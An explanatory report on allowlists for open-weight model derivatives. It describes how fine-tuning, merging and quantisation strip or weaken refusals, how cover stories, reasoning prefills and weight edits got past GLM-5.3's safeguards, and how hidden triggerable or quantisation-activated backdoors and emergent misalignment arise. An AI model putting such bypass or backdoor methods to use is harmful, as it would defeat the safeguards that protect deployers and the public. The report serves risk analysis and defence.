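# Provenance allowlists for derivatives of open AI models

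## What is a provenance allowlist, and which harms is it meant to prevent?

A provenance allowlist is a rule under which deployers may run only AI models of recognised origin. Deployers are the people and organisations that run a model in a product, a service or their own work. The rule matters mostly for open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and republish. An altered copy may look like the original but behave quite differently, and its maker does not have to tell anyone what changed. The idea comes from computer security, where organisations have long kept lists of the programs that may run on their machines.

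### Weights, and what people do to them

Models that write text or computer code are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is stored as a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes, and the finished weights, often many billions of them, hold what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, so people who want their own model usually start with someone else's weights.

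The press often calls such releases "open source". In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer "open-weight", because most developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or the full code. An outsider who lacks either cannot rebuild the model from scratch, and so cannot confirm that the published weights came from the training the developer describes.

A derivative is a model made from another model's weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on the hosting site Hugging Face, uses a working definition in which a derived model takes existing weights and modifies them through further training, quantisation or merging. A model that reuses only the architecture (the layout of the network) or the code does not count.

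This kind of further training is called fine-tuning. The person adapting the model trains it on a comparatively small set of new examples, such as medical notes or legal drafts, and the weights change to fit them. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, which the person can publish separately or merge into the model afterwards.

Merging combines several models into one and, in its simplest form, needs no training. *Data-driven Clustering and Merging of Adapters for On-device Large Language Models* (2026) describes the weighted average as the simplest method. If a connection has weight a in one model and b in another, its weight in the merged model is αa + (1 − α)b, where α is the first model's share. With a = 0.20, b = 0.40 and equal shares, the result is 0.30. The same calculation is repeated for every connection. The experiments in *Model Merging* (2026)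 used 27 models fine-tuned from the same base, because averaging the weights of unrelated models is not feasible. The parents of a merged model therefore usually share a common ancestor.

Quantisation stores each weight with less precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each; at 4 bits they take up about 3.5, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Someone who quantises a model normally wants the same model in a smaller file, although the rounding changes nearly every weight.

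### From developer to deployer

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) describes a chain that runs from the provider that trains the original model, through the hubs that host it and the adapters that modify it, to the developers who build applications with it and the people who use those applications. For instance, Meta trains Llama and publishes its weights. Another group downloads the weights and fine-tunes them for medicine, as happened with Meditron, and a hub hosts the new version alongside the original. A software firm building a medical assistant can then use either version.

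The chain can be much longer than that. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced family trees linking fine-tuned models to their parents, some with many branches. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, observe that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently across jurisdictions. One bad actor at any stage can introduce harmful behaviour, and it is hard to work out afterwards who was responsible.

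A safety evaluation covers one specific set of files, so a developer's assurances about the original model are little evidence that models further down this chain are safe. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that a model that passed may have descendants that would have failed, and that there is no mechanism for testing them before somebody uses them.

How much this matters depends on whether the safeguards are in the model's weights or outside the model. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, which changes its weights; Bengio and colleagues describe such safeguards as "baked into the model parameters". Other safeguards, such as filters, are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block any that look dangerous. A company that keeps its weights private and runs the model on its own machines can use both kinds, monitor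 for abuse and cut off customers.

Open weights come without that outer layer of filters unless the deployer installs it, and the deployer can remove it later. Casper and colleagues call external filters trivial to disable for anyone who holds the model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the same word. Without filters, the remaining safeguard is the refusal training in the weights, and anyone who makes a derivative alters those weights. Filters still help when a deployer wants them, so a weakened model behind a good filter may be safer in practice than an intact model without one. Provenance therefore covers only the model, not the finished product.

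### Permit by default, or refuse by default

*Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the software precedent for allowlists, using the older word "whitelist". It contrasts them with antivirus programs, which use a blocklist to stop what their makers already know to be bad and let everything else run. An allowlist lets only known good programs run. Items that nobody has yet classed as good or bad form a grey list, which an administrator might examine before deciding.

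The defaults matter because every list is incomplete. A harmful item missing from a blocklist will run, while a legitimate item missing from an allowlist will be blocked, leaving someone unable to do their work. Sedgewick and colleagues judge that allowlisting can be significantly more effective than antivirus software against previously unseen threats, which a blocklist would not yet include. They also say that an organisation needs dedicated staff to keep the list current, and that an outdated list may block legitimate software as soon as its maker issues an update. They recommend starting in an audit mode, in which everything runs and the system only records what the list would have blocked.

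The same trade-off applies to models, except that malicious software acts against the person who runs it, while a model stripped of its refusals may do exactly what its user wants and harm someone else. Even for software, an allowlist records only that somebody with authority approved a program, not that the program is good. Organisations also use allowlists to keep out harmless unlicensed software.

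### Three ways to recognise a model

To enforce an allowlist, a deployer needs a way to check whether a model is on it, and the model's name is not enough. Sedgewick and colleagues warn against relying on filenames, since an attacker can give a malicious file the name of a common harmless one. Model names on a hub offer no better protection.

A deployer can recognise an exact file by its cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents using a standard method. The hash doesn't depend on the file's name or location, and changing a single weight produces an entirely different one. It is useful only if someone has already established that the file is good, and each new version needs a new entry in the allowlist.

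Recognition by publisher is looser. The list names organisations, and the deployer accepts anything they can be shown to have issued, usually through a digital signature. Such a list rarely needs changing because it automatically covers new releases from listed publishers. Its weakness is the assumption that everything from a trusted publisher deserves trust. Sedgewick and colleagues note that such a rule would also let through a publisher's old versions with known flaws.

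Recognition by lineage has no close counterpart in the software manual. The deployer checks which model this one descends from and accepts it if the ancestor is on the list. The evidence might be a statement in the model card, the document published with a model that describes its origin, uses, tests and limits. It might also come from the weights. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, and methods that reconstruct a family tree from weights alone. They pair the question of identity with a second one, "What modifications has it undergone since its original release?" A rule that checks only ancestry doesn't answer that second question. A stricter rule would require full provenance, including a record of every change along the way, which is much harder to obtain.

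An allowlist can combine signatures and hashes. Sedgewick and colleagues found that using both generally gave the most accurate control over software but took considerable work to maintain.

### Who can impose a list

An allowlist applies only where whoever imposes it has control. An employer can decide which models its staff may install on company machines or call from company software. A cloud platform that runs models for customers can refuse to run any that are not on its list, which can restrict thousands of firms at once. A state can bind its own agencies, make the allowlist a condition of public contracts, or pass a law that also covers private deployers.

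Model hubs play a related role by deciding which models to host, which controls distribution but not use. Partnership on AI suggests that a hub might review the documentation for some models before accepting an upload, but acknowledges that this could make a neutral host more like a publisher.

In their software manual, Sedgewick and colleagues strongly recommend allowlisting for high-risk machines, where security outweighs freedom of use, and find it more practical where an administrator manages the machines centrally. They consider it generally not feasible on standalone computers in homes and small offices, because nobody is there to enforce it. Someone with downloaded weights and their own computer is in the same position. A law could still forbid them to run an unlisted model, but their computer would not block it.

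### Three routes to harm

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, divides the dangers of open weights into misuse and accident. A third danger, deception of the deployer, needs separate treatment because its target is the person who runs the model.

In the misuse case, someone who intends harm picks a safety-stripped derivative, a model whose trained refusals another person has deliberately removed. This user doesn't need to know how to remove safeguards, because anyone can download a model that someone else has modified. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 with tags advertising missing safeguards. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models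 take substantial computing power and expertise to run or modify, so the danger from those models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Smaller models don't have this barrier because they can run on a laptop.

Some harms are accidental. A firm may adopt a derivative that somebody fine-tuned for an innocent purpose, without knowing that the fine-tuning also weakened the model's refusals. Özcan and colleagues stress that such failures may go unnoticed because standard evaluations often do not flag them. The firm would have preferred a safer model, but its customers may discover the problem before it does.

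In the deception case, the deployer is mistaken about what the model is. A tampered model contains hidden harmful behaviour or code, or is released under another developer's name. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reported many counterfeits of Qwen2, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network and benefited only the attacker.

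Known cases of this sort are few. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site and found five malicious models, roughly one in 650,000, with 2,428 downloads between them. The title counts downloads as victims, but a download does not necessarily mean that someone was harmed. The count of five models is best read as a minimum, because a scan finds only what its author knows how to look for and would probably miss harmful behaviour that is trained into the weights and appears only in response to a particular input.

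An allowlist works by influencing which model a deployer chooses, and the three cases differ most in what the deployer wants. A malicious user wants a model that the list is meant to exclude, while careless and deceived deployers would avoid an unsound model if they could tell it apart from a sound one.

### One base model and four descendants

Suppose a well-known developer trains a base model, teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, tests it and publishes the weights on a hub. Every allowlist discussed here includes this model. Within a few weeks, it has four derivatives.

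A volunteer makes a faithful quantised copy of an open model, about a quarter of the original size. The volunteer meant to change nothing else and says so in the model card.

A hospital fine-tunes the base model on its own discharge summaries to help doctors draft new ones. The hospital didn't intend to change which requests the model refuses, but nobody has checked whether the fine-tuning did so.

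An anonymous account publishes a copy of an open model with its safeguards removed. The model card accurately names the base model and discloses that the refusals are gone, because their removal is what attracts users.

Another account, whose name differs from the developer's by one character, uploads a tampered version of the model. This version is built from the real weights and answers ordinary questions just as the original does, but it contains a hidden behaviour that its maker can trigger later. The account also copies the developer's model card word for word.

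## Why can a modified model lose the safety of its original?

All those four derivatives start from the same weights, and each may keep nearly all of the base model's abilities but lose its refusals. The refusals depend on the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and it picks up facts and skills, including some that could help a criminal. The developer then trains it further on examples of good answers and rewards the kinds of response people prefer. Some of these examples pair a dangerous request with a refusal. Training on them changes the weights until the model refuses similar requests too, but it leaves most of what the model learned earlier in place.

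In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues showed how narrow the mechanism behind refusal can be. While a model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its internal activity. A "direction" is a particular combination of those numbers rising or falling together. In each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights, the researchers found one direction that controlled refusal. When they suppressed it, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, while their other abilities hardly changed. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, so the direction was evidently a cause of refusal and not just something that accompanied it.

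In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger and colleagues later found several independent directions of this kind, so "single" was probably too strong. Refusal still seems to depend on a small part of a model's internal activity.

Safety training is also shallow in that it mostly affects how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with their versions from before safety training, and found that most of the difference lay in the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of the answer. A model that begins with an apology goes on to refuse, but one that gets past the opening without refusing tends to keep helping. Fine-tuning also changed those early tokens the most, which helps explain why people can remove a model's refusals by accident.

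### Deliberate removal

Someone who wants a model without refusals can train it on examples of compliance or edit its weights directly. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them difficult. Few developers had tried even that by 2025. In a comparison of leading AI companies that year, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, listed open-weight releases from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and recorded "no tamper-resistant safeguards" for each release.

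Removing a model's safeguards once took time and deep expertise. According to the American radio station WYSU (2026), it became much more accessible in the months before May 2026. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times article that also appeared in The Irish Times, describes a test the newspaper ran that month with Alice, an AI safety group. Using freely available software and no specialist hardware, the newspaper removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. The altered model then answered a question about the toxicity of a poison, a subject the original had refused to discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code to steal credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

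The article gives only these examples, without refusal rates from before and after the change. It shows that a non-specialist could remove the safeguards quickly, but not how complete the removal was. Google did not dispute the principle and called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests of a much larger open-weight model from Z.AI. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated settings. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) breaks that range down by method. A false story about the exercise's purpose worked 64% of the time. Supplying the beginning of the model's reasoning worked 92% of the time, which is expected if refusal depends heavily on how a response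 starts. Editing the weights worked every time, but the team ran each variant 50 times, and 50 runs without a refusal are still compatible with a true refusal rate of about 6%.

According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests in a broader test before the edit, and between 2% and 12% after it. Its score on science questions did not fall. The work took about $4,400 of computing time, and Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about $1,200. Other people had put modified versions online within days of the model's release.

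Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and Vonk warns readers to keep that in mind. Fasano and colleagues add that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. However, two of the three methods were unavailable because an outside customer can't edit Claude's weights or write the start of its reasoning. The comparison therefore reflects differences in access more than differences in how well each company trained its model.

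The 64% figure describes the original model. Somebody who downloaded an unmodified GLM-5.3 from Z.AI could often get past its refusals with a cover story. The edited copies almost never refuse, but an allowlist that excluded them would remove only the risk they add beyond the original's.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has no product to sell, draws a similar conclusion about weights. It tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found it potentially more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. But it cautioned that safeguards on open-weight models, however robust, "can be circumvented when self-hosted". The jailbreak test measured how the model responds to hostile prompts with its weights unchanged.

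The developer also cannot repair the damage afterwards. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o had made the model excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not have recalled and which was being downloaded more than three million times a month. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) similarly notes that people can remove a model's safeguards and run the copies on private systems that nobody monitors.

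### Accidental loss

A model can lose its safety even when the people modifying it, like the hospital in the earlier example, don't intend to remove anything. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned two safety-trained models on Alpaca, a popular public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, had GPT-4 grade the replies, and counted only those that received the worst possible grade.

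Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat gave harmful replies to 0.3% of the requests before fine-tuning on harmless data and 16.1% after it. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 5.5% to 31.8%. Most refusals remained in place, but a deployer could not assume that the modified models were as safe as the originals. Deliberately harmful training data did far more damage, and ten examples were enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards.

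Two things probably contribute to this loss. First, a network trained on new data tends to forget earlier behavior that the new data doesn't reinforce, and a dataset of discharge summaries contains no refusals. Second, instruction data rewards the model for doing what the user asks, which works against refusing. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that the size of the loss also depended on the training settings, and that more aggressive settings generally caused a larger loss.

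Specialist models show the same problem. Robust Intelligence, a security company, examined versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had adapted for medicine, finance and law, and published the results as *Fine-Tuning LLMs Breaks Their Safety and Security Alignment* (2024). The adapted models were more than three times as susceptible to jailbreaks as the original and over 22 times as likely to produce a harmful response. The original rarely produced harmful responses, so the adapted models' rate may still be modest. Even so, a hospital or a bank might choose models like these because they suit its field.

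The effect of fine-tuning on safety is also hard to predict. Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated safety tests while making small changes to the fine-tuning that should not have mattered, and the scores varied surprisingly widely. A single published figure for "safety after fine-tuning" may therefore depend a good deal on chance, and one team's safe result doesn't guarantee the same result for another team using a similar recipe.

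Fine-tuning can cause harmful behavior beyond weakening a model's refusals. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws that the answers didn't mention. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions, about 20% of the time on a selected set, while the original gave none. The effect disappeared when the training examples were changed so that the user asked for insecure code for a class. The fine-tuned model still refused most plainly harmful requests, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed much of the change. Flawed code is somewhat unusual training data, although a firm could collect it by accident. The researchers also found a weaker effect in an open-weight model from Alibaba.

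Merging can weaken refusals without any new training. Suppose safety training raised one weight by 0.20 in parent A, and parent B, from the same base, never had that training. Averaging the two models equally leaves a rise of 0.10. Behaviour is not proportional to the weights, so halving the rise might leave the merged model refusing nearly as often as A or hardly at all, and only testing can show which. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud et al., 2024) found that common merging methods passed on a badly aligned parent's unsafe behaviour along with its expertise. One parent's good reputation is therefore not enough reason to trust a merged model whose other parent is unknown.

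Quantisation usually weakens safety less. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) found that 4-bit versions largely kept the trustworthiness of their originals, while 3-bit versions lost a significant amount. Ordinary performance tests did not reveal the loss, so a volunteer could check that a quantised copy still writes well and miss that it has become less safe.

An attacker can also exploit the rounding. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira and colleagues (2024) built models that behaved normally at full precision but maliciously once quantised. A volunteer who quantised such a model in good faith would produce a malicious one, and a safety test of the full-precision parent would not reveal the tampering.

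Most of these experiments used models that are now at least two generations old, so their percentages are a poor guide to what would happen to a model released in 2026. But the explanation for the losses still applies, because developers still rely on training to produce refusals.

### What a compliance rate measures

The figures for stripped models are mostly compliance rates, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. These rates depend on which requests the testers choose and what they count as an answer, which may include a confident reply full of errors. They don't measure whether the replies would help anyone do harm, and removing refusals doesn't give a model knowledge it never had.

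For some requests, the model's capability hardly matters. A story describing child sexual abuse is harmful in itself, and even a weak model can write one. For a cyberattack or a biological weapon, the user needs instructions that work, so testers have to measure capability separately.

GLM-5.3 is a useful case because several groups have done so. Anthropic used ExploitBench, which NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes as a test of whether a model can develop a complete exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program) from a known vulnerability. By Vonk's account, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. A version of GLM-5.3 that never refused would still have failed about seven times out of eight.

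An attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 72% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.88¹⁰). The true figure could be much lower because real attempts are not independent. A model may solve an easy problem every time and never solve a hard one. Scores also depend on how testers count attempts. CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, and it scored GLM-5.3 at 61.1% on the same benchmark and the best American model at 100%.

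GLM-5.3 had more difficulty with longer attacks. The security firm Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once, as reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

The most worrying result comes from a less formal test that Vonk describes. An Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 spend a day looking for flaws in a popular browser, and gave the work less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. The researcher was a security specialist, and a novice might have got less out of the model. Even so, the result strongly suggests that the model can develop working attacks, not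 just talk about them.

GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, but many stripped models are small enough to run on a laptop. Two derivatives can each answer 98% of harmful requests, even if one writes working exploits and the other writes plausible nonsense. Counting stripped models as if each added the same danger would hide that difference.

### What a test of the base model is worth

A safety evaluation of a base model measures both what the model can do and what it will refuse. Capabilities tend to survive modification. The edited GLM-5.3 kept its science score, and Arditi and colleagues saw little change in the abilities of their 13 models. If the original could write exploits, a deployer should assume that its derivatives can too. Fine-tuning may also add abilities, so a derivative may be more capable than the original. Refusals are far less likely to survive, even though a deployer would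 most like to rely on them.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to evaluate the model's safety with vetted security partners. Whatever the partners learned about its capabilities still applies to the modified copies that appeared within days of release, but what they learned about its refusals does not.

How far a deployer can rely on the parent model's refusal results depends on how the weights were changed. A faithful 4-bit copy of a sound model will probably refuse much as the original did, so the parent's results are reasonable evidence about it, though a check would take little effort. Those results do not hold for a copy whose safeguards have been removed. A copy that has been tampered with to add hidden behaviour might still reproduce every one of them.

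The hospital's model is the difficult case because its history is accurate and its parent is reputable, but it may no longer refuse what its parent refused. Before adding it to a list, somebody would have to rerun the parent's refusal tests on the new weights and add requests that clinicians and patients might make, which the original developer may never have tried.

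## How many models with safeguards removed are in circulation?

Researchers have counted between about 6,000 and about 12,000 models with safeguards removed on Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million models. They have mostly counted models whose makers state in the name, tags or description that the refusals are gone, like the anonymous account's stripped copy in the earlier example. Of the four derivatives in that example, this kind is the easiest to count. Counting models like the hospital's would mean testing every fine-tuned model on the hub, and the maker of a tampered model hopes nobody will notice the tampering.

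### The whole population of derivatives

Hugging Face (2026) reported having more than 2 million public models in 2025, after the number had nearly doubled. By late October 2026, its *Models* page listed 3,192,960. That total includes speech recognisers, image classifiers and many other kinds of model as well as language models.

Nobody knows exactly how many of these models are derivatives, because the hub records a parent only when the uploader names one. In their 2025 snapshot of the hub, Laufer and colleagues could compare a parent's licence with its child's in 320,065 cases, or about one for every six models. One IBM language model headed a family of 147 models spanning five generations. It had 18 direct children, of which 13 were quantised copies and five were fine-tuned versions. Only two of the fine-tuned versions had children of their own.

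For the largest model families, Constellation Research quotes newer figures from an August 2026 report, in which Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's models. Together, that is almost 234,000 derivatives. People added between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year.

Alibaba claimed about twice as many Qwen derivatives, more than 300,000, in a statement reported by Fortune (2026). Its count may include models on other hubs, or models whose uploaders never named Qwen as the parent. The lower figure is better for comparison with counts of stripped models, since those also come from Hugging Face.

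### The 10a Labs count

The most detailed survey of models with safeguards removed is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. The company searched Hugging Face for 43 terms strongly associated with missing safeguards and 12 more ambiguous ones, including Chinese and Japanese equivalents. It also collected everything that 15 prolific producers had published. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories, each a Hugging Face page with its own set of files, usually one model.

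OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the candidates. It classed 3,471 as original stripped models, whose publishers had removed the safeguards themselves, and 8,164 as compressed copies of already stripped models. Another 547 were merges, and 178 were datasets for training models to misbehave. GPT-5 rejected the remaining 5,367 (30%) as false alarms. The repositories date from January 2024 to early March 2026.

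At least 1,055 accounts produced originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one. Copying is far more concentrated, with three accounts publishing 4,205 of the 8,164 compressed copies (52%). The largest of the three runs a partly automated service that takes requests from the public. Another had converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only 6% of them stripped models, so it was probably not selecting for them. Only 24% of the accounts that produced originals also made compressed copies.

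Monthly production nearly quadrupled after November 2025, when people began using a new program that automated the removal of safeguards. Over the previous 22 months, producers had published about 89 originals a month. Over the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month, and the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

The program may not explain the whole rise. 10a Labs attributes 54% of the originals from early 2026 to it. If that share held throughout the four and a half months, other methods would still account for about 155 originals a month, well above the old rate. Some of those may also have been made with the program, since 21% of all originals carry no sign of the method used. A growing supply of good base models probably contributed to the rise too.

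10a Labs acknowledges several weaknesses in these counts. Two repositories can hold the same weights, so the count of 3,471 originals may be too high. No human checked GPT-5's sorting, and the researchers didn't measure how many repositories it wrongly accepted or rejected. The count also misses unlabelled models, private copies, and models on other hubs, which the researchers didn't search. A few thousand originals is a safer estimate than the exact figure.

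The survey found 12,182 models with safeguards removed, including originals, copies and merges but not datasets. That is about 0.4% of the models on Hugging Face in October 2026. It is equivalent to about 5% of the 234,000 derivatives of Qwen and Google models, but that comparison leaves out ordinary derivatives of Llama, Mistral and other families. The share among all language model derivatives is therefore probably between 0.4% and 5%.

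Models with safeguards removed can attract a lot of attention even if they make up a small share of repositories. In late October, three of the first twenty models on Hugging Face's trending list had names advertising missing safeguards. Two of them were listed with 1.7 million and 2.2 million downloads, although the one with 2.2 million generates images, not text.

### Copies per original

10a Labs reports an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original (8,164 copies ÷ 3,471 originals = 2.35).

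The copies are distributed very unevenly. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of the 192 originals from a single producer, or more than nine per original. Without that producer, the average falls to (8,164 − 1,800) ÷ (3,471 − 192), or about 1.9. Many originals probably have no copies.

Most of the copies are the same model at another precision or in a file format that suits different software, so more copies do not necessarily mean more kinds of danger, but they do make the models easier to run. The number of originals is closer to the number of distinct models. The most common sizes in the survey, between 3 and 8 billion weights, fit on an ordinary laptop or gaming computer once compressed.

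### Why other counts differ

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, up to 9 September 2025. The search terms included "roleplay", which also matches models adapted to play fictional characters, whose refusals may be intact. The dataset goes back to 2023, before the 10a Labs period, but ends before the automated program appeared.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for uncensored models using the connections between models rather than their labels. They built a graph linking 17,104 language models on Hugging Face to their parent models and training data. Starting from 1,218 models known to be uncensored, they trained a program to infer which others were, and it flagged 11,598. All 84 of the flagged models they tested were uncensored, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 4%.

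Their definition, however, covers any model without adequate safeguards, including base models that never had any. The most downloaded model on their list, with more than 19 million downloads, is an early release from the French company Mistral, which had not trained it to refuse requests.

Journalists' counts are narrower than the 10a Labs researchers' count. According to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models in May 2026 whose safeguards people had removed by one particular method, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker's July count of more than 6,500 covers models with any of three tags. A count based on tags misses models whose uploaders left the tags off, whereas the 10a Labs researchers also searched for many other terms and followed individual accounts. Their March total is higher than Stokel-Walker's July total,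 but the methods differ, so this is not evidence that the number fell.

| Source | Cut-off | What qualifies | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Stripped originals, compressed copies and merges | 12,182 |
| Lin and colleagues | Published 2025 | Any language model without adequate safeguards, including base models that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Language models matching a broad list of search terms | 8,608 |
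| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with one of three tags | Over 6,500 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models stripped by one method | Over 6,000 |

A label is only the uploader's claim. Sokhansanj tested such claims by putting 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. In the September 2025 preprint, the modified models complied with 74.1% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 18.8%. The journal version, published a month later, gives 80.0% and 19.2%. The earlier figure still circulates, and 10a Labs quotes it.

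On either figure, most of the tested models had lost most of their refusals, though not all. Some of the requests concerned fraud or malicious software, while others touched on subjects that Chinese regulations restrict but an ordinary Western model might discuss freely. In the harmful instructions category, compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. The sample of 20 favoured large and recent models from each family, so the result can't establish what proportion of the 8,608 models had really lost their refusals.

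Download figures give only a rough idea of how widely these models spread, since one person may download the same file repeatedly and privately shared copies aren't counted. Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million downloads across the whole dataset, slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular unmodified Qwen model. Five accounts served 60.6% of the dataset's downloads.

It is less clear how much people use the compressed copies. Sokhansanj's article attributes only 10.1% of tracked downloads to quantised repositories, but 21.5% to a single account that 10a Labs lists as the largest maker of compressed copies. The most likely explanation is that the 10.1% is too low because Sokhansanj inferred quantisation from the repositories' descriptions and missed many quantised models.

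### Applications built on stripped models

To find out where stripped models are used, 10a Labs examined 44,705 candidate projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It identified 1,643 applications that used a stripped model, recommended one or selected one by default. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% were document-processing programs.

They judged 411 of the applications, or 25%, to be explicitly malicious. These were tools designed for hacking, fraud or writing malicious software, and tools producing content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. They classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous because their functions could serve legitimate or harmful ends.

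The figure of 411 calls for caution because security professionals also use hacking tools to test systems they have permission to attack, and a project's description may not reveal which use its author intended. Many of the applications may have few users. GitHub users give stars to projects they approve of, and the 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars in total, or roughly seven each. The survey also leaves out private services because it covers only public code, so it is a poor guide to how much crime these models support.

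The timing of new applications is more informative. Programmers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, several months before the automated program appeared, and coincided with the growth of a registry from which users can install a compressed model with one command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mentioned that registry, while those for only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The registry's default model family powered 30% of the applications.

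10a Labs concludes that convenience limits the use of stripped models more than supply does. The timing is consistent with this, but other things also changed in 2025, including the quality of small models. If the conclusion is right, the fourfold rise in production matters less than it appears, because programmers already had more stripped models than they were using.

Commercial platforms rarely offer models with safeguards removed. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 on a large service that sells access to models from many developers. Most people who want one therefore have to run it themselves, where a platform's allowlist doesn't apply.

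### Image models

The main counts above all concern language models. For image generators, the closest equivalent is in *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), which looked for derivatives that produce pictures of a particular real person. It found 34,439 derivatives tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a hub specialising in image models, with about 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Uploaders added almost 2,400 of them in December 2024.

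The tag also covers derivatives depicting people who aren't famous, including one person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also labelled derivatives of two popular image-model families by hand and identified about 2,080 that targeted real people, 96% of whom were women. None of the model cards they examined mentioned the subjects' consent. Many uploaders hinted at sexual use, which the hubs' rules forbid, so it's impossible to tell from the tags how many of the models people use that way.

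Most of these derivatives add an ability rather than remove refusals, usually through a small add-on to an unmodified base model. Of the Civitai models with the celebrity tag, 80% were add-ons of this kind. Including them in the total for stripped language models would mix two kinds of modification, but they matter for an allowlist because a deployer who checks only the base model would find a recognised name and could miss the add-on that causes the harm.

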